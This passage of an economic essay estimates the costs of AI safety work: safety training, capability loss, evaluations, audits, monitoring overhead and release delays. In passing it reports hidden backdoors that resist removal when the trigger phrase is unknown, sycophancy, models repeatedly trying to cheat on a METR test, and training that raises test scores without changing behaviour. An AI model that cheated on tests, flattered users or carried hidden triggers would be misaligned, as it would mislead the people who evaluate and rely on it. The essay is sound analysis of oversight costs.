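Two other problems gave no clear result. For sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user believes, the exponent was 0.89, or 0.83 with two more runs at the largest size, and the interval was too wide to rule out 1. The other was a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret phrase sets off. When the trainer knew the phrase, 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor at every size, but without the phrase even 4,096 examples failed at four of the five sizes. A cost estimate based on known problems could therefore leave out the ones that are most expensive to fix.

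The results are encouraging for the direct cost of training, especially relative to pretraining compute. If a developer increases the data in proportion to the parameters, a model ten times larger needs about a hundred times the compute to pretrain. Safety training would then take a falling share of the total even if its compute grew in proportion to model size (an exponent of 1).

But they don't support a forecast for frontier models, and Canale doesn't offer one. He trained small add-ons to each model rather than the whole model, and tested them with two-choice questions. The exponents also rose with model size, and in exploratory fits they were near 1 at 72 billion parameters for both false answers and risky preferences. The result for false answers also depends on the target. Larger models started closer to it, and the exponent rose to 0.57 when the target was instead to halve each model's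 own error rate.

### Paying for a better score

Suppose a developer has two sets of training data, each of which cuts bad behaviour on a safety test by 20 percentage points. The first costs $1 million, or $50,000 a point, and the second costs $2 million, or $100,000 a point. The first is the better purchase by cost per point. But if separate audits find that only the second changes how the model behaves outside the test, then the first has improved only the test score.

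*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) found a difference of this kind in experiments on older versions of Anthropic's Claude. Training on cases like those in a test improved scores on that test but not on separate audits. Training the model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas carried over much better, and cut the model's own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero.

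A developer that measures the alignment tax at a fixed level of safety should measure that level with tests that don't resemble the training data. Otherwise it may choose the training recipe with the lowest tax per point of safety score and get a model that is safe only on the test. A regulator comparing the cost-effectiveness of two rules faces the same problem, because firms will meet a fixed test in the cheapest way they can find.

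### Turning a lost score into money

A loss of two points on a test has no obvious price. Canale suggests converting it into the training compute the drop is worth, which an analyst can then price. The method starts from how scores rise with compute. Over a limited range, a reasonable approximation is that each tenfold increase in training compute adds b points. If safety training costs L points and the original training compute cost P dollars, the cost of restoring them is:

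cost = P × (10^(L/b) − 1)

The scores in Sun, Zhang and colleagues' paper provide a rough example. Between the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, the MMLU score rises from 65.4 to 73.5. The IFEval score, which measures how well a model follows precise instructions such as a word limit, rises from 54.7 to 64.3. If compute grew in proportion to size, b is about 22 for MMLU and 26 for IFEval. The table applies these values to the 7-billion-parameter model after both stages of safety training.

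| Training | MMLU loss | Compute to restore it | IFEval loss | Compute to restore it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.4 points | +15% | 12.4 points | +198% |
| With gradient projection | 2.9 points | +35% | 0.4 points | +3% |

Making up for the capability lost to standard training would take 15% more compute by one test and almost 200% more by the other. Projection was better on IFEval and worse on MMLU. The compute estimates rely on a curve through two models, which is very crude, but better data wouldn't remove the disagreement between the tests.

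The conversion also rests on several assumptions:

- *More pretraining is the cheapest way to recover the loss.* No developer would triple its pretraining compute to recover 12 points of instruction-following if some extra fine-tuning would do. The formula then gives a ceiling.
- *The lost capability is worth restoring.* If customers would pay only $3 million for the missing points, the loss to the developer is $3 million, even if restoring them would cost $10 million.
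- *The restored model would be just as safe.* A more capable model may need more safety training, which could lower the score again.
- *The developer trains for longer and doesn't build a larger model.* A larger model would also cost more to serve.
- *Nobody counts the loss twice.* An account that includes the cost of restoring the score shouldn't also include the revenue lost because of the lower score.

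### The developer's lost capability

The invented developer compares its finished model with the version it would have sold without the extra $20 million of safety training. It estimates that 2% more training compute would make up the difference:

2% × $500 million = $10 million

This adds $10 million to the developer's account, or 1% of the $1 billion it spends on developing the model. If the developer used some of the extra compute to make the model 1% larger, serving it would cost about 1% more, or another $20 million a year, which is twice the $10 million entry.

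With b at 22, the 2% corresponds to a loss of only about 0.2 points on MMLU. A score of around 70% on a test of 10,000 questions has a standard error of about half a point from chance alone, so the developer would need many tests, or a direct comparison of answers to the same questions, to distinguish such a loss from zero. A loss of one full point would be worth about $55 million, and a loss of four points, the most that Tice and colleagues found, about $260 million. If the safety training improved the model, the entry would be negative.

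## What evaluations, audits and monitoring cost

Detecting a 0.2-point loss of capability takes a lot of testing, and so does finding out whether a model could break into a company's network. Evaluators have published some prices for the second kind of test. Many are surprisingly low, but most cover only a single run of the model, which is often the cheapest part of an evaluation.

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published results for Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network so far. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs. The median run cost $168 and the fastest about $50. But AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network. The security firm SpecterOps helped build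 it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

Twelve runs at $168 come to about $2,000. Suppose five people worked on the network full-time for the five months, or about 4,000 hours in all. At $150 an hour, with 25% for overhead, their work would cost:

4,000 × $150 × 1.25 = $750,000

On that assumption, the $168 spent on model usage was less than 0.3% of the cost of building the test, and the evaluation as a whole cost several thousand times as much as the model usage.

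### What goes into an evaluation

| Input | What makes it grow |
|---|---|
| Building tasks and a secure place to run them | The number and length of tasks |
| Paying skilled people to attempt the same tasks | The number and length of tasks, and attempts per task |
| Model usage | The number of models, tasks and runs, and the length of tasks |
| Researchers who draw out a model's full ability | Each new model |
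| Outside auditors | Each audit |
| Reporting | Each model and each audit |

The first two inputs are mostly fixed costs, which an evaluator pays once and can spread over many models. With M models, the total is:

total = B + M × (S + n × k × c)

B is the cost of building the tasks and measuring how people do on them, S is the staff and auditor time per model, n is the number of tasks, k is the number of runs per task, and c is the cost of model usage per run. For GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, n is 1, k is 12 and c is about $168.

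If B is $750,000, building the network costs $50,000 per model if the evaluator tests fifteen models on it, or $250,000 per model if it tests only three. By December, AISI had reported on three models: GPT-6.2 Astra; its predecessor GPT-6 Astra, which solved the network in all 11 runs that finished; and the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

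A test that the best models always pass can't measure how much better the next one is. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) explains that the institute had built a series of harder networks since April, when a model first completed its simulation of a small, weakly defended company. So B is fixed for any one test but recurs each time models outgrow the test. Zero Energy still has some use because AISI expects to test other companies' models, and whether a weaker model passes would be informative.

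AI has not yet made this work much cheaper. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Researchers also have to draw out each new model's full ability. They give it suitable tools, rewrite its instructions and try different settings, because a model that fails with a poor setup might succeed with a better one. They also check whether apparent successes are real. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports on a test in which models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Two models' apparent gains turned out to be random noise, and models repeatedly tried to cheat. If two researchers spent a month on each model, or 320 hours in total, their time would cost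 $60,000 per model at the same hourly rate, thirty times the cost of the twelve Zero Energy runs.

Outside auditors repeat some of this work because they first have to learn how the developer's systems operate. The Future Society's estimate for the EU's AI Act uses a 2023 planning assumption of about €92,000 for one external evaluation. Reporting takes both the auditor and the developer more hours when the developer wants to check a draft for confidential information. The developer's hours don't belong here if it has already counted them as paperwork for the government.

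### Human comparison on day-long tasks

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long skilled people take to complete it. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at an eight-hour task costs at least $400. At the $150 an hour that METR assumes for skilled work in its speed-up test, the attempt would cost $1,200.

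Some attempts fail, and METR's standard method takes its times only from those that succeed. In its original 2025 study, 286 of 558 human attempts at the longer tasks were successful. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, a usable measurement of an eight-hour task costs:

$400 × 558 / 286 ≈ $780

The whole study used more than 800 human attempts, including many at very short tasks, and 2,529 hours of work. At $50 an hour, those hours would cost about $126,000.

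The cost of an attempt rises in proportion to the length of the task. Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Tasks may need to get longer quickly, because *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the length of task models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase in a year. To keep pace, an evaluator whose longest tasks take eight hours would need tasks of about eighty hours within a year, raising the cost of each attempt from $400 to $4,000.

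Evaluators often estimate how long a task takes a human instead of measuring it. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its January task set that take eight hours or more. Getting three usable measurements for each of the other 26 would cost about $61,000 if every task took eight hours, and about $228,000 if every task took thirty hours, the length of the hardest tasks at the time.

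These are not large sums for METR. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*. Finding people is probably a bigger obstacle than paying them. Lee expects METR to struggle to recruit experienced programmers for tasks that take several weeks, since many would have to quit their jobs to make time.

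#### What better measurement buys

Estimating how long tasks take people, rather than measuring it, saves money but makes the results less accurate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error in these times as large as the differences between individual people would change the estimated task length a model can handle by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the estimated rate of progress changed by less than 10% in every variation tested.

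So whether human comparison is worth paying for depends on how the result will be used. Rough estimates may be enough to show how fast models are improving. But a regulator that wants extra safeguards for any model able to do 40 hours of work needs an accurate estimate of each model's level, because an error of a factor of 2.3 in either direction could put a 40-hour model at 17 hours or 92.

Adding tasks also narrows the uncertainty. METR's January set had 228 tasks, up from 170, and the number of long tasks rose from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the uncertainty range fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. Even so, METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could move the estimate for the next model, Opus 4.6, from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

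When an evaluation has people work with the AI, the cost of their time recurs for every model tested. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), each participant worked with one of two models and had eight hours of active time to make a training script run faster. Participants using the newer model, Fable 5, got as far in about 4.4 hours as those using Opus 4.6 did in eight. Twenty participants working eight hours each would cost $8,000 per model at $50 an hour and $24,000 at $150 an hour.

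### What model usage costs

The cost of a run depends on the model as well as the task. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168, or 61% less. A better model can therefore make an old test cheaper, though evaluators then move on to harder ones.

METR's speed-up test was far more expensive. Each of six models had a limit of $10,000 per run, which covered both the model's operating costs and the computing power for its experiments, so one run of all six could cost up to $60,000. Experiments are a large expense in tests of AI research because the model has to train other models to test its ideas.

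The human comparison for that test cost METR almost nothing. Volunteers had already spent two years competing to speed up the same training run and made 82 documented improvements. METR interviewed two of them, asked an AI model for a second estimate, and concluded that people needed roughly 16 hours for each one-per-cent gain. At $150 an hour, the volunteers' effort would be worth about $250,000, though METR stresses how uncertain its estimate is. This is not an incremental cost of the evaluation, since the volunteers would have done the work anyway. An evaluator who had to commission the work would need a much larger budget.

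Longer tasks can also use disproportionately more compute. Ord, a philosopher who has studied the cost of AI agents, asked METR for the cost data behind its benchmark and learned that they were harder to interpret than he had assumed. His figures for 2025 models put GPT-5 at about $13 per hour of human work on 45-minute tasks, but $120 per hour on two-hour tasks. At those rates, a 45-minute task costs about $10 and a two-hour task $240, so a task less than three times as long costs about 25 times as much. Prices have since changed, so these figures shouldn't be applied to current models.

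The number of runs is the easiest input to adjust. If a model succeeds in all k runs, a simple lower limit on its true success rate, with 95% confidence, is:

0.05^(1/k)

With 12 successes out of 12, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on the success rate is 78%, and with 24 out of 24 it is 88%. Another dozen runs on Zero Energy would cost about $2,000, but they could cost $120,000 at METR's limit of $10,000 a run. AISI has released optstop, a tool that keeps running tests whose results are still uncertain and stops those whose results are precise enough.

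### Inputs without a price

METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Its money comes from other donors and a small part from a contract with the European AI Office. But it uses what it calls "significant free tokens" from the developers, meaning model usage it doesn't pay for. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all provided these, along with access to their models.

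A developer's accounts would therefore show no payment to METR, even though the evaluation uses the developer's resources. Economists account for such resources with a shadow price, a value they assign to something that has no market price or whose price doesn't reflect its real cost.

Free tokens are the easiest of these resources to value. Some leading developers keep more than 80% of what customers pay for model usage after the cost of serving it, according to a Barclays report summarised in 赵's *AI安全”的市场意义*. At a margin of 80%, tokens that would cost a customer $100,000 cost the developer $20,000 to provide to an evaluator. That is the right shadow price if the developer has spare chips. If it is short of chips and has to turn away a paying customer, it gives up the whole $100,000.

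Access can be worth much more than the tokens used. Before GPT-6.2 Astra's release, AISI tested a version with the cyber safeguards switched off. OpenAI doesn't sell that version to the public, so it has no list price. An assessor could start with the cost of the engineers' time spent setting up the access and keeping it secure, then add an allowance for the risk of a leak.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how seriously a developer can take that risk. Anthropic gave METR extensive access but kept the right to remove any non-public information from the published report. It redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Redaction reduces the developer's expected loss from giving access, but it also reduces what readers can learn from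 the audit, so an assessment that counts the saving should also lower its estimate of the benefit.

The developer's own staff also spend time on an audit. They answer questions, find documents and review drafts. If ten people spend a week each on this, the cost is:

10 × 40 × $150 × 1.25 = $75,000

This estimate could easily be too low, because outside evaluators often want to talk to the researchers who know the model best, and those researchers' time has a high opportunity cost.

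#### Donors' money

Donors pay METR's salaries and British taxpayers pay AISI's. These salaries are a social cost of evaluation, even though they aren't a cost to developers. If a law made developers pay for the same evaluations, the fee would be a transfer from developers to those donors and taxpayers.

METR's $71 million in commitments is for expanding its team and its research in general. METR would spend part of it even if it never tested another company's model, so the total is not a useful price for an evaluation.

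### Monitoring as a recurring cost

An evaluation ends, but a developer that monitors its models pays for the monitoring as long as they run. The 20% that OpenAI announced in August 2026 comes from its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which estimates the overhead at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". That is narrower than the headline suggests, and OpenAI adds that the overhead varies substantially between types of work. Inference is the compute that a model uses to produce its output, whether for a customer or during training.

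OpenAI requires this monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, such as code execution, with models at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, it also requires monitoring of all other inference with tools, because it decided on 7 August that the model may have critical cyber capabilities. The requirements don't cover pretraining or customers' conversations with less capable models.

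Monitoring also covers evaluations with tools, so it makes them more expensive too. If OpenAI itself ran a test like Zero Energy, a 20% monitoring overhead would add about $34 to a $168 run.

The 20% covers only compute. It leaves out the OpenAI staff who must respond when the system raises a serious alert, and the company's heavy spending on securing the places where its models run.

The baseline matters here too, because OpenAI already monitored its internal coding agents and its most advanced reinforcement learning before August. Part of its current spending may therefore replace earlier spending. The post doesn't say whether the 20% is the full cost of the new system or only the increase.

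Constantin reported at the time that OpenAI didn't plan to bill customers for the monitoring. OpenAI could still pass on some of the cost through higher general prices.

### The Barclays forecast

Barclays turned OpenAI's percentage into a forecast for the industry. It expects AI developers to spend $246 billion on compute in 2027 before any new monitoring, with $132 billion going to training and $114 billion to inference. It assumes that monitoring will cover all of the inference and the $104 billion of training that comes after pretraining, which total about $219 billion (the figures don't add up exactly because of rounding).

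20% × $219 billion ≈ $44 billion

$44 billion / $246 billion ≈ 18%

In a forecast for investors, the bank expects the cost to reach $76 billion in 2028, again about 18% of the base. The forecast's most important assumption is that monitoring will cover about 89% of all compute.

OpenAI's requirement for all inference with tools applies only to Astra, and a lot of use involves no tools, such as asking a chatbot to rewrite a letter. According to 赵, Barclays reads OpenAI's rules more broadly than this, as covering all inference by models at Sol's level or above, and expects nearly every model to be past that level by 2027.

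Applying 20% to all training after pretraining is also too broad. In reinforcement learning, the model first produces attempts, which is inference, and the developer then uses more compute to adjust the model. OpenAI's percentage covers only the inference. The forecast also assumes that other developers will adopt similar monitoring at a similar cost, though OpenAI's rules don't bind them.

The table keeps Barclays' spending figures and the 20% but changes the coverage. The lower shares are illustrative because developers don't publish how much of their compute runs with tools.

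| Inference covered | Later training covered | Extra cost in 2027 | Share of base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | $44 billion | 18% |
| 50% | 100% | $32 billion | 13% |
| 50% | 50% | $22 billion | 9% |
| 25% | 50% | $16 billion | 7% |
| 0% | 100% | $21 billion | 8% |

Coverage could still grow towards the level Barclays expects. AI agents that use tools may account for an increasing share of inference, and OpenAI widened its requirements within weeks of a security incident. For 2027, though, the $44 billion looks more like an upper bound than a central estimate, unless the overhead is well above 20%.

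Barclays also expects developers' margins on inference to fall from over 80% towards 65% in the long run as safety costs spread. Monitoring can explain only a small part of that fall. At a margin of 80%, a developer spends $20 to earn $100. If all of the $20 is for compute and monitoring adds 20%, the cost rises to $24 and the margin falls to 76%. The margin would fall to 65% only if costs rose by 75% or prices fell.

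The bank considers the cost of outside auditors' staff minor by comparison, which fits the prices above. Even a hundred audits at $1 million each would cost $100 million, less than 0.25% of the $44 billion.

### The developer's evaluations and monitoring

The invented developer spends $15 million on evaluations of its model, beyond the platform that its safety and capability teams share:

| Input | Cost |
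|---|---|
| Building tasks and a secure place to run them | $5 million |
| Human comparison | $1 million |
| Model usage | $2 million |
| Staff who draw out the model's abilities and check results | $4 million |
| Outside audits, including access and the developer's staff time | $3 million |
| Total | $15 million |

The $15 million entry is 1.5% of the $1 billion the developer spends on building the model. The first two lines are fixed costs, counted here in full against this model. If the tasks stayed useful for three models, each model's share of the $6 million would be $2 million, and the entry would fall to $11 million.

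For monitoring, the developer assumes that half of its serving compute needs coverage and that the overhead is 20%:

20% × 50% × $2,000 million = $200 million a year

This adds $200 million a year to the company's account, more than all its other entries so far combined. The figure leaves out monitoring during training and assumes that the company would have done none of this monitoring for commercial reasons. If customers would have paid for a quarter of it, for example to stop agents from deleting their files, the overhead would be $150 million a year.

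The total cost depends far more on the estimate of monitoring coverage than on anything in the evaluation budget. If the developer had to monitor 60% of its serving compute instead of 50%, it would spend an extra $40 million a year, well over twice what it spends on evaluating the model.

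## The cost of delay and of diverted compute

The hypothetical developer's $200 million a year for monitoring is the cost of running the chips. If the company has no spare chips, the opportunity cost is what those chips would have earned serving customers or training the next model, which doesn't appear on any invoice.

Leading developers have been short of chips. In its 2026 stock-market filing, which Gan quotes, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" for research, model development, customers and internal use. It also reports that demand has historically exceeded capacity. Anthropic buys most of its compute under multi-year contracts made well in advance, so it can't quickly get more when a safety team needs it.

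When compute is scarce, monitoring can displace sales worth much more than the compute itself costs. At the 80% margin that Barclays reports for some developers, compute that costs $200 million would bring in $1 billion from customers. This is an upper limit on the lost sales, and the actual loss is probably smaller, since the company might have to cut prices to sell that much more, or might take the chips from its least valuable project instead.

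Delaying a model's release can cost as much as direct spending. The developer has already paid for the model, but until release it earns nothing from it and nobody benefits from using it.

### What drug companies add for waiting

Economists have argued for more than twenty years about how to count this for medicines. A drug company pays for trials years before it can sell anything, and its investors could have earned a return elsewhere in the meantime. To include that return, an analyst increases each expense according to how long before approval the company paid it:

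capitalised cost = expense × (1 + r)^t

This is the present-value formula in reverse. At a return of 10.5%, $100 million spent six years before approval counts as $182 million.

The best-known estimates of drug development costs are by three economists who worked with the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development. *The price of innovation* (DiMasi, Hansen and Grabowski, 2003) covers 68 drugs, and *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen, 2016) covers 106. Each used data from 10 companies and included money spent on compounds that failed.

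| Return on capital | 2003 study (2000 dollars) | 2016 study (2013 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| None | $403 million | $1,395 million |
| 3% | about $490 million | about $1,670 million |
| 7% | about $630 million | about $2,100 million |
| The rate in the study (11%, then 10.5%) | $802 million | $2,558 million |

The rows for 3% and 7% are rough recalculations. For these, I assumed that each company spent all the money on one date, about six and a half years before approval in the first study and about six years before in the second.

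#### The objections

Donald Light and Rebecca Warburton, critics of the 2003 estimate, doubt that forgone profit belongs in the total. Even if it does, they argue, US government guidelines call for a discount rate of 3% rather than 11%, as quoted in *New study dismantles myth of high drug development costs*. They are only partly right about the guidelines, because Circular A-4 also gives a 7% rate, based on the return on private investment, which is closer to what a drug company gives up.

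The dispute over the rate is partly about whose cost is being measured. A company has to pay its investors the return they demand, so 10.5% may be the right rate for its own accounts. A government measuring what society gives up would normally use a lower rate. *Association of Research and Development Investments With Treatment Costs for New Drugs*, a study based on published investor reports instead of confidential data, also used 10.5%.

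The sample is harder to defend. About half of the companies the economists invited declined, according to a post on the blog Healthcare Economist, and nobody compared them with those that accepted. Light and Warburton had complained earlier, in *Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence*, that the data were confidential and that the Tufts centre received large unrestricted grants from drug companies.

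The law student Adrienne Ng reports that their own estimate was $43 million instead of $802 million. Removing the return on capital only halves the $802 million, so much of the difference has other causes. *Pharmaceutical Research Costs*, by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, recounts how critics reduced a later industry figure of about $1.3 billion. They took off half for the return on capital, leaving $650 million, and half of the rest for tax breaks, leaving about $330 million. They then objected that this average covered only the most expensive fifth of drugs, and arrived at $90 million for all new drugs.

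Deducting tax breaks is a mistake if the aim is to measure the cost to society. As Healthcare Economist points out, tax relief transfers part of the company's cost to taxpayers.

More recent work suggests that failed drugs add more to the cost of drug development than the return on capital does. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* covers 38 drugs that US regulators approved in 2019. The median direct cost was $150 million. Adding a return on capital raised it to $193 million, and then adding the cost of failed drugs raised it to $708 million. With both additions, the mean was $1.31 billion, pulled upwards by a few very expensive drugs.

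Delays for AI developers usually last weeks, so including a return on capital adds little to their cost. A return of 10.5% a year on the $1,000 million that the invented developer spends on its model comes to $7.7 million over four weeks. Lost sales are likely to be much larger. But the problem with the sample applies directly to AI, because only the developers know what a delay costs them, and they choose whether to publish it.

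### Private loss and social loss

If a launch is delayed and customers buy an equally good model from a rival, the lost sales are a transfer between developers. The same is true when customers switch because a cautious model refuses a request. If customers go without a model instead, the developer loses its profit on the sale and the customers lose whatever the model was worth to them above its price.

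So a delay usually costs a developer more than its share of what society gives up, and the pressure not to wait can be intense. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over the next five years. Frontier developers will have to outpace competitors to earn a profit on that spending.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses game theory to argue that the pressure to deploy first can outweigh even an enormous danger. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the first of two firms to deploy wins a prize worth 10, and whoever deploys, there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that costs each firm 200. A firm that deploys first expects 10 − 20 = −10, compared with −20 if it holds back while its rival deploys. Deploying is better by 10, the size of the prize,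 and the difference would be the same if the catastrophe cost 2,000. Yet both firms would do better if neither deployed.

Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which firms deploy at an expected loss, and proposes to shrink it by making developers liable for the damage or by having the winner share the prize. The result depends on the rival deploying anyway, and just as dangerously. If a firm that waits can make its model safer and still win, or if its rival also waits, the cost of the catastrophe no longer cancels out when the firm compares deploying with waiting. Tan also predicts that smaller disasters won't deter firms from racing. Two developers halted some training after security incidents in the summer of 2026, but only for weeks, so this is weak evidence against his prediction.

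If all developers wait together, customers have no newer model to switch to, so each firm loses less to its rivals and customers lose more than if one firm waited alone. A joint delay is therefore easier for companies to accept than a unilateral one of the same length, even though its social cost is higher. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together, because each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

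### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI announced in August that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. Its largest planned run was still on hold. The company wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no amount.

OpenAI's revenue doesn't measure the cost of its two-week pause in frontier model training. The company took in $6.7 billion in the second quarter, according to Liu (2026), *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. That is about $515 million a week, or just over $1 billion for two weeks, but OpenAI kept selling its existing models throughout the pause. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the next model was still coming soon and that the pause would affect later releases. The cost will therefore appear, if at all, in delayed sales of those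 later models.

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks that summer. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April. At $150 an hour plus 25% for overhead, a year of their time costs about $56 million. The opportunity cost is the value of the products they would otherwise have built, which only Anthropic could estimate.

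On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced a longer delay (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights. He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where US developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

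A day later, Lifland (2026) published an apparently contradictory estimate from the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. In the group's model of AI progress, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The postponement is short mainly because Anthropic's other research continues.

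| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Two weeks | How long OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on some models |
| At least six weeks | How much later Anthropic starts one pretraining run |
| 2 to 3 days | How much later dangerous capabilities arrive because of Anthropic's delay, according to a model |

The first two of these describe what a company did, and the third is a forecast of the effect on the technology. None is an amount of money or the time customers will have to wait for a product. The delay was meant to make Anthropic's next model safer, but the forecast doesn't measure how much safer it will be.

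People on both sides of the debate can misuse the gap between six weeks and three days. If the delay barely slows AI, it postpones neither the dangers nor the benefits by much. A critic can't fairly blame the delay for six weeks of lost medical progress and also dismiss it as too short to matter.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to do AI research, and this delay has a larger effect. If the wait applied throughout the period of fastest progress, Lifland expects it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. The waits add up because each new model helps to build the next one.

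The cost of a pause also depends on the baseline. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks fine-tuning them anyway. If so, the added delay would be shorter than six weeks, perhaps zero, but outsiders can't check. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, so investors didn't seem alarmed. But the essay announcing the pause contained other news, and one morning's share price is poor evidence of what a delay costs.

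### Who should give up the compute?

A developer that decides to use more compute for safety research can take it from customers, who then get less service now, or from capability research, which delays better models. Gan compares these options in an economic model of a single developer.

In the model, the developer starts by using 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. Its total compute doubles every six months. At full speed, the developer takes 18 months to get from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. During that time there is a risk of catastrophe, which Gan defines as a permanent loss of human control over AI. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all future risk.

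Gan assumes that the speed of capability research is proportional to the square root of its compute, so halving its share of compute cuts the speed to about 71% of what it would otherwise be. Because the total supply of chips keeps growing, this delays the finish by only 4.1 months.

Taking a little compute from research reduces the risk by 25% more than taking the same amount from customers, because safety knowledge has longer to accumulate before each new capability arrives. But it also postpones the finish, when capability research ends and its chips become available for other work. How much customers lose from that depends on how many of those chips can serve them. Gan measures this with a finishing premium, the proportional jump in the value of customer services when the work is complete:

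premium = √(share after finishing / share just before) − 1

The square root means each extra chip is worth less to customers than the one before. In the main comparison, customers have 35.2% of compute just before the finish.

| Customers' share after finishing | Premium | Cheaper source of safety compute |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (all the freed chips can serve them) | 64% | Customers |
| 63.5% | 34% | Equal |
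| 45% (none of the freed chips can) | 13% | Capability research |

The 34% and the 63.5% are the same threshold expressed in two ways. Above it, finishing the research is worth so much to customers that they lose less by giving up some service now than by having the research slowed. Below it, slowing the research costs less.

Gan then limits customers' losses to 11.5% of the services they would have received over the 18 months, or about 2.1 months' worth. If customers give up a constant share of compute, safety's share rises from 5% to 14.8% and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 58%. Concentrating the safety work at the start lowers the probability to 51% for the same loss of services. Safety's share then starts at more than a third of all compute and falls back to 5% halfway through the growth in capability. Early work protects against more of the later risk, and customers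 lose less because the models they give up are still relatively weak. If the starting probability is 25%, the same approach reduces it to 14%.

These results depend on an assumed scenario. The 75% is a judgement from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the 75% to 40%, another judgement from the same example. Assuming that a year of safety work is this effective makes extra compute for it look effective too, so the model can't be used as evidence that safety research works. The model also assumes that the danger ends when the developer finishes, and it represents rivals only as a 12-month limit on any delay.

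The thresholds are also sensitive to the assumptions. If capability research uses 65% of compute instead of 50%, the 63.5% threshold rises to 97.4%, and research becomes the cheaper source however much compute customers can use. Anthropic's filing implies that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on something other than paying customers, though this includes free users and internal use. Changing how quickly extra service loses value for customers moves the threshold from 36.5% to 240%. The framing is still useful, because compute for safety has to come from somewhere and the cheapest source depends on what the chips would otherwise be used for.

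### Forgone innovation

Critics of regulation often argue that its main cost is the products that never appear. Joshua Levine's *Opportunity Cost of State and Local AI Regulation* (2025), published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes this case. He writes that a rule's short-run cost is the expense of administering it plus the output that people forgo, and that its long-run cost also includes the projects and inventions it stifles. He thinks this matters more for AI than for most technologies because AI, like electricity, can improve almost every other industry. He cites forecasts that AI could raise world output by 2 to 10% within a few years.

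Even a short delay to AI's benefits could cost far more than the hours spent complying with a rule. Suppose AI brings benefits of $1 trillion a year and a rule postpones all of them by two and a half days. The loss is about $6.8 billion, which is more than the estimated ten-year cost of California's whole package of privacy rules.

But few rules postpone all of the benefits. Customers who have to wait for a new model can still use the old one, so they lose only what the new model adds. If that is 5% of the benefits, the same delay costs about $340 million. Levine doesn't estimate how much innovation any particular law would prevent, and without such an estimate we can't infer much about the cost of a rule from the total value of AI.

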